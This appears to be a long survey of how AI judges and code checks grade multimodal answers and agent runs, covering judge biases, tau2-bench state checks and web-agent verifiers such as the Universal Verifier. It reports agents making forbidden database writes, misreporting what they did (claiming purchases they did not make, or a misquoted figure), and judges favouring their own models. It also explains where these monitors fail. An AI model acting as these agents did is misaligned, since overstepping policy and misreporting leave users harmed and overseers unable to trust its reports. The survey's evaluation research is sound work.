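A planted fault usually leaves the rest of the output unchanged, but real answers also differ in how much information they contain. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* shows how that difference can mislead a judge. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer explains that the picture doesn't show the name, while the other gives a name and claims that it is written on a bench. People chose the first answer, but the judge chose the second. When asked the question directly, the same model correctly answered that the image doesn't reveal the name.

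The paper calls this informativeness bias, meaning a preference for answers that add facts, explanations or examples, even false ones. It measures the bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is also the more informative one, minus its accuracy when the better answer is the less informative one. For GPT-4o, this was

85.3% − 26.3% = 59.0 points

Overall accuracy on a benchmark can hide a bias of this size. GPT-4o still scored 66.5% because the better answer was the less informative one in only 32% of the pairs. If the two kinds of pairs had been equally common, it would have scored about 56%. Removing the image lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point, presumably because it had mostly been choosing based on the text.

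GPT-4o also labeled which answer in each pair was more informative, without access to the image. This may inflate GPT-4o's measured bias, since the labels could partly reflect its own preferences. But Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 40.6 points on the same labels, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-4o.

The proposed remedy, BIRCH, has three steps:

1. The judge corrects each answer against the image. If an answer mentions a "Boeing 747" and the model of the plane isn't clear, the corrected version says "a commercial airliner".
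2. It merges the two corrected answers into one reference, which is about as detailed as the originals.
3. It compares the original answers with this reference and picks the better one.

BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8% and cut its informativeness bias from 59.0 to 44.8 points. Its second step matters because a judge that just uses its own answer as the reference tends to reject correct details missing from that answer. This simpler method slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, to 65.1%.

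However, GPT-4o with BIRCH was right only 45.3% of the time when the better answer was the less informative one, which is still worse than guessing. The judge can fail to correct a false claim in the first step, or choose the more detailed answer even when the reference contradicts it. BIRCH also roughly doubled the running time in a test on a small open model.

Judges' scores can depend on an answer's wording as well as its detail. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that rewording 96 answers about images, without changing their claims about the images, raised their scores from all three judges. In training data labelled by AI judges, the preferred answers had 1.48 times as many hedging phrases, such as "appears to be", as the rejected ones. After training on that data, a model used 2.3 times as many of these phrases as before.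 A developer who looked only at the judge's scores could mistake this change in style for an improvement in accuracy.

### Images that should make no difference

Judges that neglect images required for a task can also be influenced by unnecessary ones. In the "kick the bucket" test that Omar and colleagues ran in September 2026, a picture that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of labels, and a picture of the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. For comparison, keeping the picture but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%.

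The pictures changed the judges' labels, but the judges did not use the pictures as evidence. Of the labels that differed between the two pictures, only 37% moved towards what the pictures showed, fewer than the 50% expected by chance. Judges that passed the alt-test in at least one set-up were steadier than the rest, but the pictures affected them too.

MM-JudgeBias (Lee et al.) found a similar result when it attached either an unrelated photograph or a blank image to text-only tasks. GPT-5 mini's scores were equally stable in both cases, at about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means no change. For two other judges, the photograph reduced stability somewhat more than the blank image did, so the content of an irrelevant image can also affect scores.

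Omar and colleagues didn't measure how often people change their own labels when they see the same sentence twice, so the 20% has no human baseline. All of their pictures showed some meaning of the phrase, and the judges ran with their reasoning modes off. Still, if the task doesn't require an image, the developer should leave it out of the judge's input instead of telling the judge to ignore it.

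### Position, length and self-preference

Three biases known from text judges also affect multimodal judges. Zhao and colleagues measured them by showing each pair of answers in both orders. They paired a reference answer with a flawed copy to test for position bias, with a padded copy (more than 100 characters longer, with no added content) to test for length bias, and with the judge's own answer to test for self-preference. The table gives results for five of the seven judges.

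| Judge | Picked the same position in both orders | Picked the padded answer in both orders | Picked its own answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13.7% | 2.9% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% | 4.1% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 52.8% | 30.2% | 87.8% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 8B | 30.6% | 80.3% | 70.7% |
| Kimi-VL A3B | 62.7% | 19.2% | 14.8% |

GenArena corrects for position bias by counting contradictory verdicts as ties. This would turn 13.7% of GPT-5.4's pairs into ties, but it wouldn't help with the roughly one pair in five where GPT-5.4 picked the flawed answer both times.

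Length bias seems to be mostly a problem for weaker judges in this test, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely preferred an answer because of padding alone. Making the two answers equally long is one remedy, but it doesn't remove the preference for informative answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* reports that this only reduced GPT-4o's informativeness bias from 59.0 to 44.6 points. BIRCH also reduced GPT-4o's length bias, measured the same way, from 32.9 to 20.3 points.

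GPT-5.4's 94.2% could reflect extreme self-preference, or its answers may have been better than the references. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tried to separate bias from quality. They had 12 models each write captions for 4,500 images and then score all 54,000 captions, with and without human-written reference captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. They adjusted the scores for how strict each judge was and for how well each model's captions did with all the judges. After these adjustments, an unbiased judge would rate its own captions no higher than expected.

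All 12 judges rated their own captions higher than expected. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average of 0.80 out of 1, while GPT-4o gave the same captions 0.69. Some judges also favoured models related to them, so developers who want a neutral judge should choose one from outside the graded model's family. Koyama and colleagues report that using a weighted panel of several judges reduced the bias without making the scores less accurate. A panel drawn entirely from one family would probably help much less, because its members may share the same preferences.

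## Should an agent's success be checked by code or by a model?

Testers can sometimes avoid the biases of model judges by using code to check an agent's result directly in a database or a file. But code checks can also be wrong, and they can't cover everything that matters to a user.

### How a state check works

tau2-bench tests customer service agents for companies such as an airline and a shop. The agent chats with a simulated customer and has tools that read the company's database or write to it. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a flight, and the airline's policy allows it:

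1. The harness loads a database in which the reservation is active.
2. The agent looks up the reservation and calls the cancellation tool, which changes the record.
3. After the conversation, code compares the final database with the one that a correct run would have left behind.
4. The run passes if the two match.

*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the airline tasks, requires the database to match the correct one exactly. If the policy forbids the cancellation, the database should remain unchanged, so an agent that cancels anyway fails. Sometimes the test includes more than the database. *PolicyGuide* (2026) also lists assertions in ordinary language that must hold.

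Desktop programs rarely keep everything in one database. For *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write an inspection program for each of 33 desktop applications. The program for a browser can query its debugging interface, and the one for an office suite can read the open document or parse the saved file. The benchmark's 1,000 tasks average about seven checks each, and a task's score is the share of its checks that pass. GPT-5.4 averaged 88.4% but passed every check on only 68.3% of tasks.

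### What code can miss

A state check covers only what its author thought to include. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample check for a task that changes the style of all the text in a document. The code collects the values of one property, such as the font, from every element with relevant content, and passes the run if the only value it finds is the expected one. As printed, this check would also pass an agent that deleted every page but one, as long as the remaining text had the right font.

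Comparing whole databases would catch that kind of damage, but it wouldn't show how the agent reached the result. An agent might cancel a reservation without checking whether the policy allows it, and happen to be right. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of the airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, which found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data were hidden policy violations, even when the final database was correct.

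An exact-match check also fails any valid result that its author didn't foresee. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven airline tasks in which the policy leaves more than one reasonable answer. The next version of the benchmark, tau3-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. Two of the seven depend on the same policy clause, but the revision allows a workaround in one and refuses it in the other. The maintainers did this by rewriting each task's instructions to the simulated customer, so the policy is as ambiguous as before.

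Some qualities of an agent's work are hard to determine from any file. In the diagram program Draw.io, code can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the boxes. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks out of OpenComputer because code couldn't fully check them.

### What a model can miss

A model that reads the trajectory can accept a solution nobody planned for, detect a skipped step, or judge whether a slide looks good. But it has only the record of the run, which may not contain the evidence it needs. In OpenComputer, agents sometimes typed two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones, which looks almost the same in a screenshot. Other evidence was hidden in a collapsed panel or had scrolled out of a terminal window.

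The harness may also truncate the record before the model receives it. Im added a model to some tau2-bench runs to approve or reject each database write, but the harness passed it only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one run, a tool's reply gave the order's status at character 950, so the model never received the status and rejected a legitimate change five times. A developer who saw only the verdicts could easily blame the model for the harness's fault.

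### How often each matches people

Wei and colleagues sent 120 completed OpenComputer runs to human annotators, then graded them with code and with a model judge, using the same checklist for both. The judge first picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, then examined the screenshots from those steps and could ask for more. Code matched the human verdict on 113 runs (94%), and the judge matched it on 95 (79%). The gap was smaller on single checklist items, where code agreed with the annotators 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%, because one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task.

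The tasks favoured code because Wei and colleagues had kept only ones that code could check. They had also debugged the code thoroughly. An earlier version matched human judgments on 85.2% of the same runs, so debugging accounted for more than half of the code's lead over the judge.

To find the bugs, they ran a strong agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the code's verdicts with a model's. The code was at fault in 76 runs, about one in six, although the inspection programs had already passed their software tests. An automatic repair procedure fixed 68 of these cases. The model helped find errors in the code even though it was the weaker grader. This method can't find an error that the code and the model both make.

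Lv and colleagues had models write both the tasks and the checks. One model proposed a task and its check, a second reviewed the logic, and a third tried the task on a live desktop. This cost about $1 per accepted task, and 94.5% of the checks were executable. Experts who reviewed 160 runs agreed with the checks' verdicts on 82.5% of them. The checks wrongly passed 11 runs and wrongly failed 17.

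That 82.5% agreement is less impressive given how many runs succeeded. The experts accepted 117 runs and rejected 43. The checks passed about 26% of the runs the experts rejected (false positives) and failed about 15% of those they accepted (false negatives). On the 100 runs in everyday software such as Chrome and LibreOffice, the checks agreed with the experts 78% of the time. A check that passed every run would have agreed 82% of the time, because the experts accepted 82 of the 100. The checks also passed half of the 18 runs the experts rejected. On 60 runs in scientific software, agreement was 90%.

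The audit shows that a deterministic check can be wrong about as often as some model judges. It doesn't show that a model would have done better, because the samples are small, with ten runs per application, and no model judge graded the same runs.

### Consistent but wrong

The most detailed comparison is Im's, from November 2026. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 90 airline and retail tasks three times under each of four conditions, with different safeguards against bad writes. That made 2,160 episodes (an episode is one full conversation with a customer). Im graded each of them in four ways:

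- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones.
- A model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and the tool calls, without the correct answer or the company's policy.
- The same judge graded the episodes again with the policy.
- A simple rule compared two facts: whether the task called for any database write, and whether one took place. The episode passed if the two facts matched.

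When the judge without the policy graded an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

These figures imply that the judge passed about 96% of all episodes, which explains its consistency. A judge that passed every episode would agree with itself 100% of the time and with the benchmark's scoring on 53% of episodes, only slightly less than the real judge did. Repeating a verdict shows that a judge is consistent, but a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time.

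Agreement between two judges has the same weakness. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of agents' research ability, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model gave the same verdict on 93% of 9,874 checklist items. Qwen passed 648 of the 715 items on which they differed. Without human labels, nobody can tell whether Qwen was too lenient or DeepSeek too strict.

Im and a colleague therefore labelled 120 episodes by hand, working separately and without seeing any grader's verdict, and then settled their differences. The following figures are weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes. On whether the agent had handled the request correctly, the benchmark's scoring agreed with the human labels 82% of the time and the judge agreed with them 58% of the time. Marking every episode correct would have agreed with them 57% of the time. Nearly all of the judge's errors were false passes.

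### The forbidden writes

In 11 of the 120 episodes, the agent changed the database when it should have left it alone, for example by cancelling a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. The judge passed all 11, both with and without the policy. Some of the conversations had exceeded the judge's input limit, so Im repeated the test with complete transcripts and added two stronger models. The table also shows how each grader did on all 53 episodes with a wrong decision about writing to the database, and on the 55 in which the agent did everything right.

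| Grader | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong write decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

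The rule caught every forbidden write, but Im's definition guaranteed that result. Im counted an episode as a forbidden write only if the human labels marked the decision as wrong and an unexpected write had taken place, and the rule tests for unexpected writes. The rule missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions overall, more than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In 25 of those 29, the task required a write and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

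The rule also had information that the judges lacked, namely whether the task called for a write. Part of its advantage may come from this information rather than from being code. A fairer comparison would give it to the judges too. Giving them the policy was not enough, because it made little difference to the weaker models and made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that it marked 40 of the 55 correct episodes as failures.

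Eleven cases is also a very small sample. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly passed 6 of them, which gives a rough 95% interval of 23% to 83% for its true miss rate. The uncertainty is probably larger, because episodes from the same task tend to resemble each other. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly passed 10 of the 11, and the lower end of its interval is 59%, so there is good evidence that this small model from April 2025 misses most forbidden writes. The study provides much weaker evidence of how often a strong current judge would miss them.

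The rule flagged such writes in 60 of the 540 episodes without safeguards (11%), and all but two of those episodes were airline tasks. Im's safeguards, including the model that approved writes, did not significantly reduce these writes.

The last column of the table shows that code can reject correct work. The benchmark's scoring marked 9 of the 55 episodes that people considered fully correct as failures. AgentRewardBench, a 2025 test of graders for web agents, also found that rules under-report success. Code can have bugs too. The rule-based labels in *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) matched some actions with the results of unrelated ones. Avoiding such errors takes work on every task, because someone has to specify the correct final state and think of acceptable alternatives. The simple rule takes much less work because it needs only one fact per task, but it is also much less thorough.

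### Combining code and a model

In a hybrid design, code grades whatever it can check in the result, and a model grades the rest. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional computer work built with more than 250 experts, uses this design. Its 1,490 tasks range from radiology to animation. Code alone grades 93.2% of the published task types, and grading the rest involves a model.

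The most common pattern is "gate-and-score", in which the output must pass a basic test before it can earn any points. In one task, the agent programs a machine tool to cut a part. Code first simulates the cutting, and a collision means a score of 0. Otherwise, it samples 10,000 points on the surface of the simulated part and measures their distance from a reference part:

score = 0.70 × share within 0.3 mm + 0.30 × share within 2 mm

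If 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm and 95% are within 2 mm, the score is 0.56 + 0.285 ≈ 0.85. The same part would score 0 if there were a collision.

The models answer narrow questions. In one video task, the agent must replace the green screen behind a bird with a new background, matching a reference frame. Code measures how well the outlines match, and a vision model checks that the agent edited the clip instead of submitting the original. In a task about textures on a 3D object, one question is whether the result is free enough of obvious seams and stretching to pass. Code then combines the answers into a score. Sun and colleagues avoid asking whether a result looks right overall, because they consider that question too vague to separate a correct result from a nearly correct one. They also worry that a new version of the judge could change the leaderboard order without anyone noticing.

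Gates can be harsh. One agent had to transcribe an orchestral recording and deliver a printed score, a MIDI file and a screenshot. It exported the MIDI file but apparently not the other two, so it got 0 before the code compared any notes. That is reasonable if a client needs all three, but the 0 doesn't show whether the agent can transcribe music.

The preference for code also affects which tasks get into the benchmark. Reviewers reject a task if it can only be graded by asking a model whether the result looks correct. Sun and colleagues would turn down "Design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because code can compare the copy with the original. The benchmark therefore probably tests how well agents reproduce a known result more than how well they design something new.

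### Which to choose

Code should check every requirement that can be verified from the final state. A model should grade only the rest, by answering narrow questions, and its answers shouldn't overturn a failed state check. This follows from two results. In OpenComputer, code beat the judge by 15 points on tasks suited to code. In tau2-bench, the benchmark's scoring agreed with people more often than any judge did on whether the agent had handled the request correctly.

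The rule applies only to code that the developer has tested on real runs with human labels. Untested checks can be as bad as SCALECUA's were on everyday software. It's also worth having a model judge the same runs and investigating any disagreements with the code, since Wei and colleagues' automatic comparison of the two exposed dozens of errors in the code.

On a real retailer's website, a model or a person has to grade the run. The tester can still note in advance whether each task should end in a purchase, cancellation or other change, and compare that with the harness's log of what the agent did. If the log is complete, this will catch a purchase that nobody asked for, though not a purchase of the wrong shoes.

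## How does a model judge a long run by an agent, and how well?

Whether a long run succeeded may be visible in only one of a hundred screenshots. Methods for judging such runs differ mainly in how they get that screenshot to the judge.

### Showing the judge the screenshots

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4V the task, the agent's final answer and the screenshots, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. On 300 tasks, the judge agreed with people 75.3% of the time when it received only the last screenshot, 81.3% with the last three and 85.3% with all of them. With all the screenshots, its kappa was 0.70, about the same as the agreement among the human annotators before they discussed their labels. The agents could take at most 15 steps, so even the full set of screenshots was small.

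The judges also favoured their own models. He et al. had GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o each judge agents built on all three models, and each judge gave its own model's agent the highest success rate. Claude 3 Opus gave its own agent 61.6%, while the other two judges ranked that agent last.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found two weaknesses in this design. A long run has too many screenshots for the judge to handle well, and the agent's final answer can contain false claims that the judge accepts. Their own judge, WebJudge, works in three steps:

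1. A model lists the key points of the task. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Only screenshots that reach a set threshold go on to the next step.
3. The judge receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns success or failure.

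Xue and colleagues had people label runs by six agents on 300 tasks on live websites. With o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge. Runs by one agent, OpenAI's Operator, often exceeded 100 screenshots. As they got longer, WebVoyager's judge agreed with people much less often, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

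WebJudge doesn't receive the agent's final answer, so false claims in that answer can't mislead it, but it also can't check whether the answer is correct. If a user asks for a shop's opening hours, and the agent opens the right page but reports the wrong hours, WebJudge can't detect the mistake.

Both designs are still in use. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) follows WebVoyager's protocol and gives the judge the agent's answer and the final 15 screenshots. For a run of 60 steps, that would leave out about the first three quarters. *StructAgent* (2026) uses a judge modelled on WebJudge. The judge agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs, with 7 false passes and 14 false failures. The paper gives its false positives as 4.7%, but that is 7 out of all 150 runs, so the share of failed runs that the judge passed must be higher.

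### AgentRewardBench and the 70% ceiling

The first large test of such judges was *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, April 2025). It collected 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks, and experts labelled each run for success, side effects and repetition. None of the 12 judges tested had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge passed were failures.

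Many of the mistakes came from trusting the agent. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened a product in the first row but described it in its written reasoning as the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge's explanation stated that the agent had bought it.

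Judges were even worse at detecting side effects. When GPT-4o mini flagged one, it was right only about 7% of the time.

Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge with o4-mini on the same runs in the same month and reached a precision of 82.0%, above the earlier 70% ceiling. This was partly because the judge was strict. Experts rated the agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet as successful on 55.1% of its WebArena tasks, while WebJudge rated it as successful on 33.3%.

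The experts' labels are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the experts had marked as successes and considered 8 of them failures. In one of these, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be disagreements with the experts about how strict to be.

### Judges that are agents themselves

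A judge can also choose its own evidence. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave a judge tools for inspecting the files a coding agent leaves behind. They tested it on 55 AI development tasks, such as training a classifier and plotting its results, with 365 requirements in total. Three experts graded the coding work, then debated their differences until they reached a consensus.

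Zhuge and colleagues added the judge's tools one at a time when evaluating the coding agent OpenHands. When the judge could only answer whether a requirement was met, it matched the consensus on 65% of requirements. Adding a map of the project's files raised agreement to 76%, the ability to read files raised it to 82%, and a tool for finding the file relevant to each requirement raised it to 90%. A judge without these tools matched the consensus on 60% to 71% of requirements, depending on whether it received a detailed record of the run.

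Some additions made the judge worse. Giving it a memory of earlier verdicts hurt because one mistake could lead to others, and letting it plan its own investigation made it unstable. These results come from GPT-4o-era systems, and current models are much better at planning.

Individual experts matched the consensus on about 86% of requirements for OpenHands, slightly less often than the judge did. This is a good result for the judge, because the experts had shaped that consensus themselves, which should have favoured them. The judge also took only two hours and about $31, while the experts spent 86.5 hours. But it was reading code and files, which are easier to search than screenshots.

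*VeriCUA* applies the same idea to computer use. Its judge can search a recording of the run or, if the machine is still available afterward, query the files and databases on it. The judge can't accept the agent's statement that it has finished as sufficient evidence that a requirement was met. If the agent reports saving a note, for example, the judge has to find the saved note. The judge can also abstain when the evidence is inconclusive.

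On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this judge had a false positive rate of 13.9%, compared with 27.9% for a plain judge built on the same Gemini model. On Android phone tasks, the rates were 7.7% and 15.4%. Some of the improvement comes from abstaining, because these figures count an abstention as a verdict of failure, which can't be a false positive. The judge abstained on 22% of the OSWorld runs, and its verdicts on the rest matched those of the benchmark's own code 88.7% of the time.

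### The Universal Verifier, step by step

The most thoroughly documented judge of long web runs is the Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase published in April 2026. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, without access to the run.
2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
3. For each criterion, code picks the most relevant screenshots, up to five in a typical run.
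4. A model examines those screenshots and extracts the evidence for or against the criterion.
5. The verifier removes conditional criteria whose condition turned out to be false.
6. It compares the rubric's other assumptions with the evidence. For example, the rubric may assume that a product is on sale when the shop has discontinued it.
7. It scores the rubric with the screenshots and compares the result with an earlier score based only on the agent's actions and text. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot counts.
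8. It searches for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate and deducts points for them.
9. A separate call decides whether the user got what they asked for.
10. A final step classifies each failure and records where in the run it happened.

A run with 47 screenshots took about 65 model calls, many of them in parallel.

Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics. An early version often added requirements that weren't in the task. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and then find songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, and the agent got 5 points out of 9. Without those three criteria, it got 5 out of 6, which is enough to pass.

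The model has to write the rubric before it sees the run, because otherwise it tends to write criteria that the agent happened to meet. *VeriCUA* instead inspects the recording or machine before writing its rubric, to learn where an unfamiliar program stores its files. It tries to avoid the bias by requiring every mandatory criterion to follow from the user's instruction. Neither paper compares the two orders.

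Criteria also have to be independent. One task asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name. The agent picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. It lost points for picking the wrong singer but not for the lookup.

Comparing the agent's text with the screenshots catches errors that people easily miss. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. In another run, a user wanted to compare shipping costs for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the cart. A rubric can't list every such side effect in advance, so the verifier searches for them separately.

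### Controllable and uncontrollable failures

The process score is the share of available points the agent earned, leaving out criteria that don't apply. Suppose a user wants running shoes in size 42 for less than $80, in blue if possible and otherwise in black. The agent finds a blue pair for $79 but tells the user that they cost $69. When the agent tries to add them to the cart, the site requires a login that the agent doesn't have, and the agent reports this to the user.

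| Criterion | Points earned | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| Find shoes for less than $80 and report the price | 3 | 4 |
| Choose size 42 | 3 | 3 |
| Choose blue | 2 | 2 |
| Choose black, if there are no blue ones | – | Doesn't apply |
| Put the shoes in the cart and go to the checkout | 3 | 3 |

The process score is 11/12, or 0.92, but the outcome is a failure because the user has no shoes. The agent gets full marks for the last criterion because the login wall was outside its control. With no points for that criterion, its score would be 8/12, or 0.67. If the black shoes had counted for two points, the score would be 11/14, or 0.79, just under the 0.8 pass mark that Rosset and colleagues use.

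Their list of uncontrollable failures includes CAPTCHAs, sold-out products and closed businesses. Controllable failures include choosing the wrong product, inventing information and giving up after one attempt. The distinction matters for training because punishing an agent for hitting a login wall could teach it to avoid good strategies. But the distinction can be hard to draw. For example, an agent might trigger a CAPTCHA by clicking too fast.

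The outcome score also depends on judgment calls. Rosset and colleagues count a run as a success if the agent stops just before a payment it has no permission to make. AgentRewardBench's experts failed the agent that left the cereal in the cart. Two graders with different rules about permission could disagree about many shopping tasks even if both read the screenshots correctly.

### How much better is it?

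Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench to compare the verifier with older judges. Its runs are all by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, and have human labels for both process and outcome. The team's own experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled another 106. The table shows how well each judge matched the outcome labels.

| Judge | Model | Kappa, internal / external | False positive rate | False negative rate |
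|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.24 / 0.12 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0.18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 0.22 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.57 / 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed run, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. This trade-off is sensible for choosing training examples but less suitable for measuring success rates, because it understates how often agents succeed.

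Giving the older judges a stronger model, GPT-5.2, helped only modestly. It made them much stricter, so they passed fewer failed runs but also rejected more successful ones. WebJudge's kappa on the internal runs fell from 0.44 to 0.33.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, not the model. Their tests on the internal runs support this for kappa. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge with the same model. But the Verifier's false positive rate with GPT-4o was 0.36, so the near-zero rate also depends on a strong model.

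The choice of judge can greatly change an agent's published success rate. On WebVoyager's tasks, Fara-7B succeeded 74.6% of the time according to the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. The same change of judge lowered the success rate of an agent built on GPT-5 from 90.6% to 71.0%.

The true figure for Fara-7B is probably higher than 37.9%, given how many successes the verifier rejects. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the external error rates gives

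(0.379 − 0.08) ÷ (0.69 − 0.08) ≈ 0.49

and the internal rates give about 0.55. These are rough estimates, since the error rates come from different tasks. Still, they suggest that the old judge overstated the agent's success by 20 points or more, and that the new one understates it by 10 or more.

### Does it agree with people as well as people do?

Rosset and colleagues claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. On the external runs, its kappa with the human labels was 0.58, and the annotators' kappa with each other was between 0.53 and 0.57.

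However, the annotators labelled each run twice, first without the verifier's output and then after reading its verdict and reasons. The verifier's kappa of 0.58 was measured against the second set of labels. Against the first set, its kappa was only 0.39, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs that people had independently judged successful.

The verifier looks better on raw agreement. It matched the blind labels on 79% of runs, and two annotators matched each other on 80%. But most of the runs were failures, so a strict judge could often agree with people even if it rejected most of the runs they counted as successes.

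After reading the verifier's reasons, annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. One explanation is that the verifier found real errors. One annotator described a task to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator had passed the agent because it set all the right filters, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. In another run, the agent found the list of maps the user wanted but never gave it to them.

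The other explanation is that people went along with a detailed, confident argument. Both probably happened, and the study can't separate them because annotators read only the verifier's side. Asking new annotators to read the best case for each verdict would be a fairer test.

With the error rates from the blind labels, the same formula would put Fara-7B's corrected success rate on WebVoyager's tasks at nearly 100%, which is hard to believe. All the external figures in the table use labels that people had revised after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons, which put the older judges (WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge) at a disadvantage.

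The internal labels don't have this problem, but Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier on those 140 runs, testing each new version on them and keeping what worked. The kappa of 0.64 is therefore probably somewhat too high for new runs. The false positive rate of 0.01 is also uncertain, because the published figures imply that only about 59 of the internal runs were failures. A true rate of 0.05 would be compatible with the result.

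I therefore think that the Universal Verifier is clearly better than the older judges at rejecting failed runs, but that the claim of human-level agreement is unproven.

### Can an AI design the verifier?

A human expert developed the verifier in 32 experiments over three weeks. Rosset and colleagues then asked whether Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, could do the same work. They deleted all of the roughly 2,000 lines of instructions for the verifier's models and left only the code and the general design principles. The agent could rewrite the instructions and test them on the internal runs. It had to raise kappa without raising the false positive rate, and the system undid any change that broke this rule. A second agent checked that the first wasn't copying test examples into the instructions.

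After about a day, the agent's verifier reached a kappa of around 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert's. The agent mostly fixed individual errors, for example by adjusting a threshold. The expert drew general rules from many errors, such as separating minor faults from ones that ruin the result, and these rules produced the largest gains.

When the agent started from the expert's best version, it made a slight improvement. Its most useful change was to pass the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome. If the agent under test had at least 95% of the points, the verifier had to identify a specific serious problem before failing it.

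It is hard to tell how much of this improvement was real. Running the same instructions repeatedly gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71, and a repeat measurement showed that chance had raised the first score of the version with the agent's best change. The agent also chose among versions using the same 140 runs. Newer models may well do better than Opus 4.6, but confirming that would require fresh labelled runs.

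### AgentHorizon: the right work for the wrong instruction

Another way to get reliable labels is to construct runs that must be wrong. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, October 2026) did this with 166 hours of recordings of people working on Windows, macOS and Linux. Annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one important requirement, and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Each recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other.

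For example, one instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows 115 steps of competent work in two design programs that produce a logo with a pentagon. The judge can notice the error only by checking the shape against the instruction.

The benchmark has 1,373 items, with 523 successes and 850 failures. The median run has 121 steps. Lù and colleagues set aside 162 items for development and divided the rest by difficulty. Three open models judged each item eight times, and an item went into the hard set if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right.

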